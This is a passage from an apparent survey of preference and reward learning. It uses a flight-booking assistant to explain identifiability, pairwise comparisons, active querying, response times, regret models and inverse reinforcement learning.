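Comparisons identify less when each one stays within a single context. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the example of choosing whether to keep or replace an engine. With low mileage, keeping it is worth 1.0 and replacing it −0.5. With high mileage, the values are 0.2 and −0.5. A common method for inferring rewards from choices returns 0.24 and −1.26 for low mileage, and 0.30 and −0.40 for high mileage. Both gaps, 1.5 and 0.7, are correct, but the recovered value of keeping a high-mileage engine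 is higher than that of keeping a low-mileage one, which is the wrong way round. An assistant that has only compared flights to Rome with each other, and flights to Oslo with each other, has the same problem when recommending a city.

Error-free comparisons reveal mainly the order of a person's preferences. If the traveller always ranks the flights A, D, B, C, her utilities could be −6.5, −6.7, −7 and −9, as they in fact are, or −1, −2, −3 and −4. The difference matters when an option has an uncertain outcome, such as a standby ticket that puts her on A with probability 0.8 and on C otherwise. Under her true utilities, the ticket's expected utility is −7.0, so she should take D. Under the second set, it is −1.6 against −2 for D, so an assistant using those numbers would choose standby. The exact ambiguity depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons can never distinguish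 a set of rewards from the same rewards multiplied by a positive number. In some environments, they also cannot detect any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero.

Comparisons of lotteries recover the missing distances. The analyst offers the person a choice between D for certain and a gamble between A and C, then adjusts the odds until the person has no preference. If this happens when the probability of A is 0.92, D lies 92% of the way up from C to A. The same procedure puts B at 80%. Skalse and colleagues show that a complete set of such comparisons fixes the value of every journey once the analyst has chosen a zero and a unit, as with a temperature scale. This works for error-free answers, but it assumes that people value a gamble at the average of its possible results, which many people don't do.

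### How noise reveals strength

Under the logit formula, a person who makes mistakes reveals more than one who doesn't, because mistakes become less frequent as the gap in value between the options grows. With β = 1, the traveller picks A over B with probability 0.62 and A over C with probability 0.92. The log odds are 0.5 and 2.5, so C falls short of A by five times as much as B does. If the traveller always picked A, the analyst could not tell a flight slightly worse than A from one much worse.

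The table shows how much this affects what unlimited repetitions would reveal about the value of an hour to her. The assumption that only price and layover matter still holds.

| Options that the analyst repeats | Error-free choices | Logit choices, β known | Logit choices, β unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | At least $37.50 | $50 | More than $37.50 |
| A against B, and A against C | $37.50 to $300 | $50 | $50 |
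| All four flights at once | $40 to $300 | $50 | $50 |
| All six pairs of the four flights | $40 to $90 | $50 | $50 |

To see why β matters, let w be her weight on an hour, so that A's lead over B is 4w − 1.5. She chooses A over B with probability 0.62, so β × (4w − 1.5) = 0.5. If β is 1, then w is 0.5 and an hour is worth $50. If β is 0.5, then w is 0.625 and an hour is worth $62.50. Her choices between A and C give a second equation, β × (3 − w) = 2.5, and only w = 0.5 and β = 1 satisfy both.

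This calculation fixes her weight on price at one unit per $100. If the analyst lets that weight vary too, doubling both weights and halving β leaves the predicted choices unchanged, because they depend only on β multiplied by the reward. So her choices can show that an hour is worth $50 to her, but not how strongly she feels about the hour or the $50. This doesn't matter for choosing flights, but it does if the assistant has to weigh her wishes against her husband's, because a careful person with mild preferences can produce the same data as a careless person with strong ones.

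Skalse and Abate prove that, within the logit model of demonstrations, a wrong β only rescales the learned reward and leaves the ranking of plans intact. They also prove that no other error in the model comes with this guarantee. If β differs between situations, for example because she takes more care over expensive trips, the learned ranking of plans can be wrong. The top-ranked plan will still be the best one in the original environment as long as the action she takes most often in each state is the best one. That condition fails if she habitually books whatever the website lists first.

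The shape of the noise also matters, although replacing Gumbel noise with Gaussian moves the estimate only from $50 to $51 an hour. Suppose instead that the traveller misclicks one time in ten, however large the gap between the options. Her answers then contain no information about how strongly she prefers one option to another. An analyst who applies the logit formula with β = 1 will infer that an hour is worth $92 from A against B, $150 from A against D and $80 from A against C. The disagreement between these estimates is at least a warning that the model is wrong.

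*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) shows that an analyst can sometimes recover strength of preference without assuming the shape of the link function, the curve that turns a gap in value into a probability of choice. Comparisons among three or more options make this possible because the gaps must add up. Without that constraint, a different curve could offset any stretching of the gaps. For example, D beats B by 0.3 and A beats D by 0.2, so A must beat B by 0.5. If the analyst squared the gaps, they would become 0.09, 0.04 and 0.25, and the first two would no longer add up to the third. When gaps of every size occur in such combinations, the only stretching that always preserves the sums is multiplication by a constant.

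Rich enough comparisons therefore determine the reward up to its scale and a separate additive constant for each context, with β absorbed into the curve. The argument assumes that answers become more reliable as the reward gap between options grows, which rules out the traveller who misclicks at a constant rate. It also assumes that the same curve applies to every pair. This is a strong assumption for flights, because people find it easier to compare two flights with the same layover than two that differ in everything. Four flights also don't provide gaps of every size, although an analyst who can invent prices and layovers could come close.

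### Comparisons and demonstrations side by side

In the table, error-free bookings from four flights place the value of an hour between $40 and $300, and error-free answers about all six pairs narrow the range to $40 to $90. The upper limit falls because one of the pairs is B and C. A traveller who prefers B to C accepts five hours of waiting to save $450, so an hour is worth at most $90 to her. Her bookings don't show this preference because she always takes A.

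Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that unlimited comparisons in general leave less ambiguity than unlimited demonstrations, although the reverse can be true with only a few answers. They measure ambiguity by the volume of the set of feature weights that fit the data. A demonstration implies that the chosen path is at least as good as every other path from the same start. Unlimited comparisons include all of these judgments, so any weights that fit the comparisons also fit the demonstrations. Comparisons can also rank two inferior paths, or paths with different starting points, which demonstrations don't do.

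The proof assumes that choices are error-free, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the analyst may ask about any two paths. It also assumes that at least one comparison adds something the demonstrations did not imply, which is most of what Larian and colleagues set out to prove. The advantage of comparisons over demonstrations therefore comes from the range of questions an analyst can ask. If someone only compares their favourite option with the alternatives, their answers contain no information that a demonstration would not.

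Their result also treats a demonstration as a preference for one definite path, which works when outcomes don't depend on chance. Suppose the traveller regularly books D when the standby ticket is available. If D is at least as good to her as an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C, an hour must be worth at most about $64 to her. The analyst could not infer that limit from any ranking of the four definite flights. Skalse and colleagues accordingly find that, in some environments, error-free comparisons of definite paths are not enough to work out the best plan, whereas demonstrations of the best plan obviously are. The analyst can close this gap by also asking for comparisons between gambles.

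How much a wide range matters depends on the next decision. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that most methods pick an arbitrary reward function from those that fit the data and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the action whose worst result across the remaining candidates is least bad. Suppose the traveller needs one of two new flights, E at $500 with a four-hour layover or F at $700 with a one-hour layover. With a range of $40 to $300 an hour, choosing E could cost her up to $700 in lost value and choosing F up to $80, so the assistant should book F. With a range of $40 to $90, choosing E could cost her up to $70 and choosing F still up to $80, so it should book E, which is better by $50 at her true value of $50 an hour.

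The rule chose the wrong flight in the first case, but it limited the possible loss to $80. Lazzati and Metelli use this worst-case loss to measure how uninformative the evidence is for the decision, and an assistant could use it to decide whether to ask another question. The rule gives an extreme candidate the same weight as a likely one, so an assistant with good reason to think $300 an hour is implausible should take that into account.

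### Moving to a new environment

An assistant often learns in one setting and acts in another, for example when the traveller changes jobs and starts flying from a different city. In the simplest kind of failure, some feature never varied in the old setting. If all her old routes had daytime connections, no number of bookings or comparisons on those routes can show what she thinks of a night in an airport. Larian and colleagues prove that whenever a new environment contains a difference between paths that the old one could not produce, some wrong reward function fits everything in the old environment but fails in the new one.

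They also tested a remedy in simulated grid worlds with the same reward function but different layouts. An algorithm picked the most informative layouts and then the most informative feedback within them. In the simpler of two domains, the learned rewards led to perfect plans on unseen layouts, while the same amount of randomly selected feedback led to clearly worse plans. The algorithm needed about four to twelve layouts on average, depending on the domain and the kind of feedback. But it chose them using the true reward function, which nobody knows for a real traveller, so the experiment shows that a few well-chosen layouts can be enough but not how to find them in practice.

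A learned reward can also fail when every feature is familiar and only the odds change. One candidate for the tight connection assigns 0 to making it and −5 to missing it, and the other assigns −2 and +3. Both average −1 when 20% of passengers miss the connection, but at an airport where 40% miss it, the first averages −2 and the second 0. The traveller should therefore avoid that airport if the first candidate is right and choose it if the second is. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the odds differ, data that leave S′-redistribution open place essentially no limit on what the learned reward implies. Even a tiny change is enough, because the analyst can move arbitrarily large rewards between the possible results.

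Skalse and Abate show that changing the discount factor causes similar trouble. An analyst might change it to correct for the traveller's impatience. In the Frankfurt example, the extra 1.8 for arriving cancels the penalty of 2 for leaving only when γ is 0.9. At γ = 0.5, the penalty for leaving counts for only 1, so every route through Frankfurt gains a bonus of 0.8 for no reason. A larger Φ could make this bonus arbitrarily large.

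These are worst cases, and they depend on how freely the reward function can vary. The problem with the odds disappears if rewards can depend only on the present state and the action, because the analyst then can't move reward from one result to another. But that restriction is an assumption about the traveller, who may well care whether she makes her connection. Using data from several environments is safer, and Skalse and colleagues also suggest it. Bookings at both airports would rule out the candidate who enjoys missing flights, because she would prefer the riskier airport.

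### Why behaviour cannot separate values from errors

All the results so far take the choice rule as given, assuming either that the traveller makes no errors or that her errors follow a known pattern. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine what happens when the analyst must also learn the pattern of errors from her behaviour.

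Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward function, which is what she values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes all her biases and limitations. Together, the two parts produce a policy, which gives her action in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst already knows the whole policy, so no further observation can help. The analyst's task is to infer the reward function and the planner from the policy.

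Without further assumptions, a person's behaviour can't identify her reward function, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces her actual behaviour. An assistant that doesn't know which reward function is right also risks a large loss. Whatever it does, under at least one candidate its result falls short of the best possible by at least half the largest shortfall that any behaviour could produce.

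A scientist would usually prefer the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that the principle doesn't help. Their argument uses strange accounts of a person that fit her behaviour perfectly.

| Account of the traveller | Planner | Reward function |
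|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Usually picks what suits her, with some human errors | Dislikes cost and waiting, at $50 an hour |
| Indifferent | Produces her actual behaviour whatever she values | Zero for everything |
| Perfect | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Perverse | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else |
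| Reversed | Treats her values as if they were the opposite, then plans as in the reasonable account | Likes cost and waiting |

The proof begins with the fact that running any correct account's planner on its reward function produces her policy. A program for the account therefore needs only a short addition to become a program for the policy, so even the simplest account cannot be much simpler than the policy.

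Conversely, adding a few lines to a program for her policy produces the indifferent, perfect or perverse account. In the perfect account, the reward function runs the policy and returns 1 if an action matches it and 0 if not, and the planner searches for the action with the highest reward. These three accounts are therefore almost as simple as any account can be. The reversed account only adds two minus signs to the reasonable one, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite either.

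Armstrong and Mindermann prove this much, provided that the programming language can express these basic operations briefly. They also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the reasonable account is more complex than the three simple ones. A reasonable account has to state exactly how large each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers that people have just seen can affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, across and within cultures, about what counts as an error, so a reasonable account contains information about whoever is judging as well as about behaviour. If the conjecture is false, simplicity might favour the reasonable account over the three simple ones, but the reversed account would remain an alternative.

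Armstrong and Mindermann consider several ways to avoid the result by changing the measure of simplicity. One counts running time as well as program length, since the perfect account may have to run the policy once for every available action. They sketch a proof that efficient versions of the strange accounts remain, as long as the planner has access to the reward function's code. Another penalises complexity in only one of the two parts, but the indifferent account has the simplest possible reward function and the other two have very simple planners. A third requires both parts to be about equally complex. This removes the three simple accounts, but an analyst can build new ones that use the indifferent account in some situations and the perfect account in the rest. The requirement also leaves the reversed account, whose parts are about as complex as the reasonable ones.

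A more natural objection is that people work out each other's values all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these did not come from observation alone. This reply is persuasive, and it makes the theorem less discouraging, since an analyst can build the same assumptions into a model. For example, a traveller with β = −1 who loves waiting makes the same choices as one with β = 1 who hates it. Requiring β to be positive rules out the first account, and hardly anyone would object to that requirement.

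Ordinary biases are the harder cases, and people do disagree about them. A positive β does not show whether the traveller takes the first flight on the list because she is careless or because she values a quick decision. The logit formula treats a consistent habit as a preference, so using it assumes an answer without any evidence about her.

Looking at how a person reaches a decision might help identify her values. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want the money and be judging her odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and think he has the better hand because he seems confident. She calls either way, but if she were a program, an analyst could tell from her code whether she had looked at the cards or at her opponent. The analyst would still have to assume that a variable with a name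 like "probability of winning" represents that probability, and nobody can yet read a human brain in such detail.

The theorem also applies if we ask the traveller what she prefers, because her answer to a comparison question is something she does and so is part of her policy. If she says she prefers A to B, then under the reversed account she prefers B and gets the answer wrong, just as she gets her bookings wrong. Asking her which of her past bookings were mistakes produces more behaviour of the same kind. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's assessments of their own values can change even with the order of the questions, and that some people change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument.

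Questions are still worth asking, because learning from the answers requires more plausible assumptions. To learn from her bookings, the assistant has to assume that she noticed all the flights, understood them and had no bad habits. To learn from a calm answer about two flights on a screen, it has to assume that she understood the question and meant what she said, which more answers from her cannot prove.

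## Collecting and fitting pairwise comparisons

An assistant that accepts those assumptions can start asking. With about twenty answers instead of unlimited data, it has to choose its questions carefully. Most methods follow the same steps:

1. Choose the features that may matter to her, such as price and layover, or prepare a pool of complete options.
2. Choose two options to compare.
3. Ask her which she prefers.
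4. Update the estimate of her reward function.
5. Stop if another answer is unlikely to change what the assistant does. Otherwise return to step 2.

### Fitting the answers

The simplest way to fit the answers is maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make her answers most probable. Suppose she compares flights A and B on ten days and takes A six times. Her log odds of taking A are ln(6 ÷ 4) = 0.41. With β = 1, these log odds should equal A's lead over B, which is 4w − 1.5, where w is her weight on an hour. So w is 0.48 and an hour is worth $48. If she had taken A seven times, the estimate would be $59.

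If she chooses A all ten times, there is no finite best fit, because a larger weight always makes those answers more probable. The analyst can cap the weight or use Bayesian updating, starting from a range of plausible weights. Bayesian updating also shows how uncertain the estimate is, which the assistant needs for choosing the next question.

### Choosing the next pair

Suppose the assistant knows only that an hour is worth between $0 and $300 to her, and that she never makes a mistake. The best question then splits the range in half. The assistant can offer two flights whose layovers differ by four hours and whose prices differ by $600, so that she should be indifferent if an hour is worth $150 to her.

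| Extra price to save four hours | Price per hour | Does she pay it? | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $150 | No | $0 to $150 |
| $300 | $75 | No | $0 to $75 |
| $150 | $37.50 | Yes | $37.50 to $75 |
| $225 | $56.25 | No | $37.50 to $56.25 |
| $187.50 | $46.88 | Yes | $46.88 to $56.25 |

Five answers narrow the range to less than $10. The third question has the same price and layover differences as A against B.

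When answers are noisy, no single answer rules anything out, and the assistant needs a more general way to compare questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) and *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) both choose the question with the highest expected information:

expected information = H(answer) − average H(answer, if her weights were known)

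H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answer is. It is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. The average is over the candidate weights, each counted in proportion to its current probability.

With β = 1, the two equally likely candidates from the first section, $50 and $20 an hour, give probabilities of 0.62 and 0.33 that she picks A over B. Her answer should therefore shift the assistant's belief somewhat, and the expected information is 0.062 bits. Comparing B with C gives 0.022 bits. Comparing A with C gives only 0.001, because under both candidates she will almost certainly take A. If she never made mistakes, comparing A with B would give a full bit, since one answer would show which candidate is right.

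Because of the subtraction in the formula, a question has zero expected information if its answer is equally unpredictable under every candidate. If the assistant showed her two identical flights, for example, her answer would be a coin toss under every candidate. For the same reason, the rule favours questions that she can answer confidently. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) also notes that robots can frustrate people by asking difficult questions.

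These methods usually plan only one question ahead, since planning a whole sequence would take too much computation. *Batch Active Learning* points out that the person still has to wait while the computer chooses the next question. An assistant can avoid the wait by choosing several questions at once, but then it can't use the answer to one when choosing the others.

### What noise does to the count

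The five-question procedure works badly when the traveller makes mistakes, because one wrong answer permanently excludes her true value. The table shows how often the procedure keeps $50 in the range, and how many answers a better procedure would need to produce a 95% range $10 wide.

| How she answers | Chance that five halvings keep $50 | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Without errors | 100% | 5 |
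| Wrong one time in ten, whatever the question | 59% | At least 9 |
| Logit formula, β = 5 | 46% | About 16 |
| Logit formula, β = 1 | 13% | About 385 |

The logit figures are much worse because the questions get harder as the range narrows. At β = 1, she answers the first question correctly with probability 0.98 and the fifth with probability 0.53. When the layovers differ by four hours, n well-placed answers give a standard error of about $50 ÷ (β√n). Twenty answers at β = 1 give an estimate of roughly $50 plus or minus $22.

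Comparing flights that differ more would reduce the number of answers needed. If the layovers differed by ten hours, about 62 answers would be enough at β = 1. This assumes that the tenth hour bothers her as much as the first and that she answers just as reliably, and both assumptions are doubtful.

Often the assistant doesn't need such a narrow range. Flight A is the best of the four if she values an hour at between $40 and $300, so the assistant can stop asking once it is fairly sure she values it at more than $40. *Asking Easy Questions* likewise counts the person's time and effort against asking more, and tries to stop when further questions are no longer worth it.

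### Finding the best option with ten questions

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a single user of a generative AI model. Its method, UserAlign, starts with a question such as what to cook for dinner. The model writes 20 answers, and a second model converts each into 64 numerical features. Ten comparisons can't determine 64 weights, but UserAlign only has to find which of the 20 answers the user likes best.

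In each round, UserAlign shows the user its current best option and the alternative that could beat it by the largest margin under any weights not yet ruled out. It stops when that margin is negligible. A first version modelled noise in the answers with the logit formula, but it needed too many questions. The practical version treats every answer as error-free and discards all weights that contradict it. If no weights remain, it uses those that fit the answers best.

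The researchers tested the method on 960 crowd workers, who each made 10 comparisons of dinner suggestions or 20 of images. The workers then compared the final choice with the model's default answer. Half the workers played an assigned character, and the other half followed their own tastes. The table shows how often the second group preferred the final choice to the default.

| Selection method | Dinner, 5 questions | Dinner, 10 questions | Images, 10 questions | Images, 20 questions |
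|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random option, no questions | 43.8% | 43.8% | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| Random pairs, then best fit | 73.3% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| UserAlign | 79.2% | 85.8% | 79.8% | 82.4% |

Asking any questions at all made the biggest difference. Choosing them well added 1.5 to 9 percentage points, but each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so none of these four gains is conclusive alone. The gains for dinner were larger, about 11 points, among workers who played a character, perhaps because a character's tastes are simpler. The number of questions was fixed, so the study didn't test with real people whether UserAlign stops asking questions at the right time.

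Assuming that a person answers without error is reasonable in a short session about dinner, where a mistake does little harm. The assumption would be riskier for an assistant that applies what it learns to every later booking.

### Ties and ratings

A plain comparison records which option she prefers but not by how much. The simplest addition is an "about the same" button. If she presses it only when two flights are within $20 of each other in value to her, then pressing it for A and B shows that an hour is worth between $32.50 and $42.50 to her. The assistant learns more from this than it would from her choosing either flight, but it needs to know the $20 threshold to calculate the range. A common shortcut is to count a tie as half a vote for each option, which pulls the estimate towards the point of indifference, here $37.50.

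She could also say whether her preference is slight or clear. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tested such ratings on MultiPref, a collection of judgments by 227 crowd workers about AI-written text. The ratings raised a reward model's score on a separate benchmark by only 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. People's reports of how strongly they feel are noisy, and two labels give little information about strength.

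### Response times

How long she takes to answer is a third source of information about the strength of her preference. Psychologists have found that people decide faster when one option is clearly better, in tasks ranging from judging which of two numbers is larger to choosing a favourite colour.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, use this regularity to solve a problem with random utility models. Suppose the traveller prefers A by 1 unit on seven days in ten, and prefers B by 4 units on the other three, when money is tight. She picks A 70% of the time, but on average she prefers B by 0.5 units. An analyst who assumes symmetric noise will conclude that she prefers A, and can't detect the mistake from her choices alone.

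Response times can, because her rare choices of B would be quick. Let p be the share of times she picks A, and let F(A)(t) and F(B)(t) be the shares of her A choices and B choices that she makes within t seconds. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that A has the higher utility, or at least an equal one, if

F(B)(t) ≤ p ÷ (1 − p) × F(A)(t) for every t

Whatever the time limit, she must have picked A within it at least as often as B. If she takes two seconds to choose B and six to choose A, the condition fails at three seconds and the analyst should draw no conclusion. The proof assumes only that a larger gap in value at the moment of choice produces a faster answer. It doesn't require knowing exactly how the gap affects speed or assuming anything about the shape of the noise.

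If the noise is symmetric, response times also reveal preferences between options she has never compared. Suppose she takes A over D slowly and A over C quickly. Then D is probably closer to A in value, and she should prefer D to C. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the analyst should compare percentiles of her response times rather than averages, using the percentile (1 − p) ÷ p for each pair. With β = 1, that means the 82nd percentile of her times for choosing A over D and the 8th percentile for choosing A over C. If the noise also has the same shape for every pair, the analyst can predict how often she would pick D over C.

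All of this requires the distribution of her response times for each pair, which means asking her the same question many times. With only twenty answers, an assistant has to assume more. For example, *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025), which models a single decision maker, assumes that response times follow a gamma distribution (a family of skewed curves) that depends on the gap in value. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds that response times add the most information when preferences are strong. That makes sense, because someone who nearly always picks A over C reveals little by doing so again, but her speed still varies with the size of the gap.

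ResponseRank makes weaker assumptions, using only the order of response times, and only within groups where they are comparable, such as one person's answers. Within each group it ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest, then fits a reward function in which faster answers tend to have larger gaps in value between the chosen and rejected options. It also adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the bottom of each ranking, so that the fit favours giving each option she chose a higher value than the one she rejected. For a group with one comparison, this is the ordinary logit fit.

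ResponseRank matched the ordinary method using 61% to 83% of the data when response times were simulated, but it did not help with the real response times in MultiPref. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect this was because the workers also had to rate and justify their choices, so the recorded times covered much more than the decision. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair was a better signal of preference strength and raised the benchmark score by 3 points, but an assistant with one user doesn't have several people's judgments to compare. An assistant that uses response times should show one question at a time with nothing else to fill in, and should check that the times improve its predictions of the user's later answers.

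### Judging the decision or the outcome

So far the traveller has compared complete flights. When people compare stretches of a longer activity, they may judge something other than what the analyst assumes. Most methods assume that people add up the rewards within each stretch, a total called the partial return. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give the example of two short clips, one of a car speeding towards a brick wall without yet hitting it, and the other of a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would prefer the second.

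Knox and colleagues propose that people judge regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible decisions. When nothing depends on chance,

regret = value of the starting position − (rewards along the way + value of the final position)

where the value of a position is the total reward that the best plan would collect from there. Regret then takes the place of partial return in the logit formula, with lower regret more likely to win. When outcomes depend on chance, each decision is judged by its average result, so buying a losing lottery ticket and buying a winning one have the same regret.

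The difference matters for the traveller's tight connection. As before, the connection is worth 0 to her if she makes it and −5 if she doesn't, or −1 on average. Suppose a longer connection, which she can't miss, is worth −0.5. The assistant shows her two past trips, one where she made the tight connection and one where she took the longer one. If she judges outcomes, she will prefer the first trip with probability 0.62. If she judges decisions, she will prefer the second with the same probability. If the assistant mistakes her judgment of the decisions for a judgment of the outcomes, it will conclude that she likes longer waits even when there is no risk.

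To test which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught crowd workers a game in which a van earns or loses money as it drives across a grid, so the researchers knew the true reward function. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On held-out answers, the regret model gave the actual choice a typical probability of 57%, slightly better than 54% for partial return and compared with 50% for guessing. Both models led to near-optimal driving when they learned from many answers, but the regret model did so more often when they learned from few.

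Partial return also has a serious weakness in tasks that end when the person reaches a goal. If the two stretches are equally long, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the predicted answers. A learned reward of +1 per step can therefore fit as well as the true −1, and a van that maximizes it will never arrive, because each extra step adds reward. An assistant that keeps extending a trip may have learned such a reward.

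Researchers have often assumed that people judge partial return and still obtained good results. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain why in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023). If people actually judge regret, a method that assumes partial return learns how much worse each action is than the best one available. Using those numbers as a reward leads to the same best plan, as long as the estimates are accurate. But they describe how good an action is in the old environment, so there is no reason to expect them to work after the traveller moves to another city.

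Researchers can also try to change how people answer instead of changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with a similar game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught groups of ten people to calculate either partial return or regret, which brought people's answers closer to the model they had learned. When the researchers switched to a different game, the training in partial return still worked, but the training in regret had no measurable effect. The participants trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating, and people's untrained answers already fitted regret fairly well.

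Changing only the question was easier but had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards partial return, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on how well answers fit regret. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to draw attention to expected results instead moved people towards judging decisions. These results are tentative because each group had only nine or ten people, but they suggest that an assistant should avoid asking "Which trip do you prefer?" about past trips. It could ask which trip turned out better and, separately, which booking she would make again without knowing how it would turn out.

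### Effects of the options on the screen

Showing two options side by side can change which attributes matter. Christopher Hsee demonstrated this in 1996 with two second-hand dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries and in perfect condition, the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both valued the larger one more. When each person saw only one, people gave the intact one a higher value, because they couldn't tell whether 10,000 entries was a lot. Similarly, the traveller may pay extra for three centimetres of legroom when she sees the two figures side by side, then not notice the difference on board. The assistant can detect this by asking her to rate some flights individually and checking whether her ratings put them in the same order as her comparisons.

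A third option can also change the choice between the first two. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that people choose an option more often when the menu also contains a slightly worse version of it. Suppose the assistant adds a flight at $620 with a two-hour layover, which costs more than A and has a longer layover, but a shorter one than B. The logit formula predicts that the probability that she chooses A falls from 0.62 to 0.48. If she chooses A more often than before, the formula is wrong about her, and no value of β can correct it. Showing only two flights at a time reduces this problem, but she books real flights from long lists, so her answers may not predict her bookings.

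The assistant may also fail to show her anything she wants. Pădurean and colleagues acknowledge that UserAlign can only choose from the answers it generated at the start. The best of twenty dinner suggestions could still be a poor one, and you couldn't tell from the comparisons alone. The traveller may pick A over every other flight when she would rather take a night train. A "neither" button would let her reject both options. The researchers in the van experiments offered a "can't tell" button and discarded those answers, which makes fitting a model easier. For an assistant, such answers could mean that the options lack something she cares about.

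### Answers that change from day to day

Two studies of kidney transplants measured how often people contradict themselves. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order.

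The researchers ran two versions of the study and analysed answers from 19 people in the first and 52 in the second, after excluding those who answered fewer than half the questions. In the second, people almost never changed their minds about three easy cases. On three controversial ones, they gave something other than their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time, and only five of the 52 were consistent on all six questions. Careless clicking doesn't explain this, because every choice required confirmation and people went back less than 2% of the time.

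The pattern partly supports the logit formula. People were less consistent when their other answers implied that they gave the two patients similar priority. They also took longer when they went against their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one question, which fits the formula if slow answers indicate close decisions.

But some of the variation seems to go beyond noise on close questions. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second version, models of the same person from two different sessions agreed 83% of the time on average. Models of two different people agreed 78% of the time, although these were fitted to more data. When the researchers replaced the participants with a fixed rule that never made errors, models from different sessions agreed 89% of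 the time. So limited data accounted for much, but not all, of the disagreement between sessions.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the experiment with more people. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions, again of 60 comparisons each. Six questions appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question, and more often when a question involved more trade-offs.

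The researchers divided the participants by how consistent their answers were and how much their fitted models changed between sessions. The 147 who were stable in both respects relied on fewer features over time, possibly because they were getting tired or had worked out what mattered to them. The 153 who were unstable in both respects kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. Models trained on one person's answers made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for this group than for the stable one, and in most tests the errors grew as the training data got older.

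This unstable group also answered faster than people whose answers varied but whose models stayed the same. A quick answer can therefore reflect either a strong preference or little thought, which is another reason to interpret response times cautiously.

These were hypothetical life-and-death decisions by people with no medical role, so the percentages may not carry over to flights. The traveller has booked many trips and may be surer of what she wants. An assistant can check by repeating a few questions some days apart. The repeats will also show how accurate its predictions could be. If her answers vary around a steady average, it should use a lower β and ask more questions. If they move steadily in one direction, it should give more weight to recent answers, unless she was getting tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone often can't distinguish these cases, and recommend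 asking people for their reasons.

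## Collecting and fitting demonstrations

The traveller's past bookings are on record before the assistant asks her anything, and each one is a demonstration. Learning from them takes four steps:

1. Record what she did and the situation she was in.
2. State what else she could have done.
3. Assume how she plans, including what she expects to happen and how reliably she picks the best action.
4. Infer the reward function that best explains the record.

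The second and third steps rest on guesses about her, and a wrong guess in either can ruin the estimate.

### From Ng and Russell to maximum entropy

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 2000 as a search for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour the best available. Many functions do this, including one that gives zero to everything, so they required the person's behaviour to earn more reward than every alternative by a margin. According to Rawat and Rust, critics objected that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor. If the traveller books A on most trips and B on a few, no fixed values for the two flights can make each one better than the other.

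In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Ng turned to feature totals, such as the hours a person spends waiting. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a system that matches the person's totals earns the same reward as she does, even though her behaviour doesn't fully identify the weights. Maximum entropy IRL, developed later by Brian Ziebart and colleagues, assumes the most random pattern of behaviour that has the right totals. That pattern follows the logit formula, which Jeon and colleagues justified by the same reasoning.

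Suppose that in her last ten bookings from the four flights, the traveller took A six times, D three times and B once. Her average layover was two hours. At $50 an hour and β = 1, the formula predicts an average of 2.6 hours, so matching her record requires a higher weight on an hour. If her weight on price is held fixed, the predicted average matches hers at $74 an hour. The standard error is about $21, so $50 is still quite plausible after ten bookings.

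Matching the totals gives the same answer as maximum likelihood. For a record with several steps, the likelihood of a candidate reward function is

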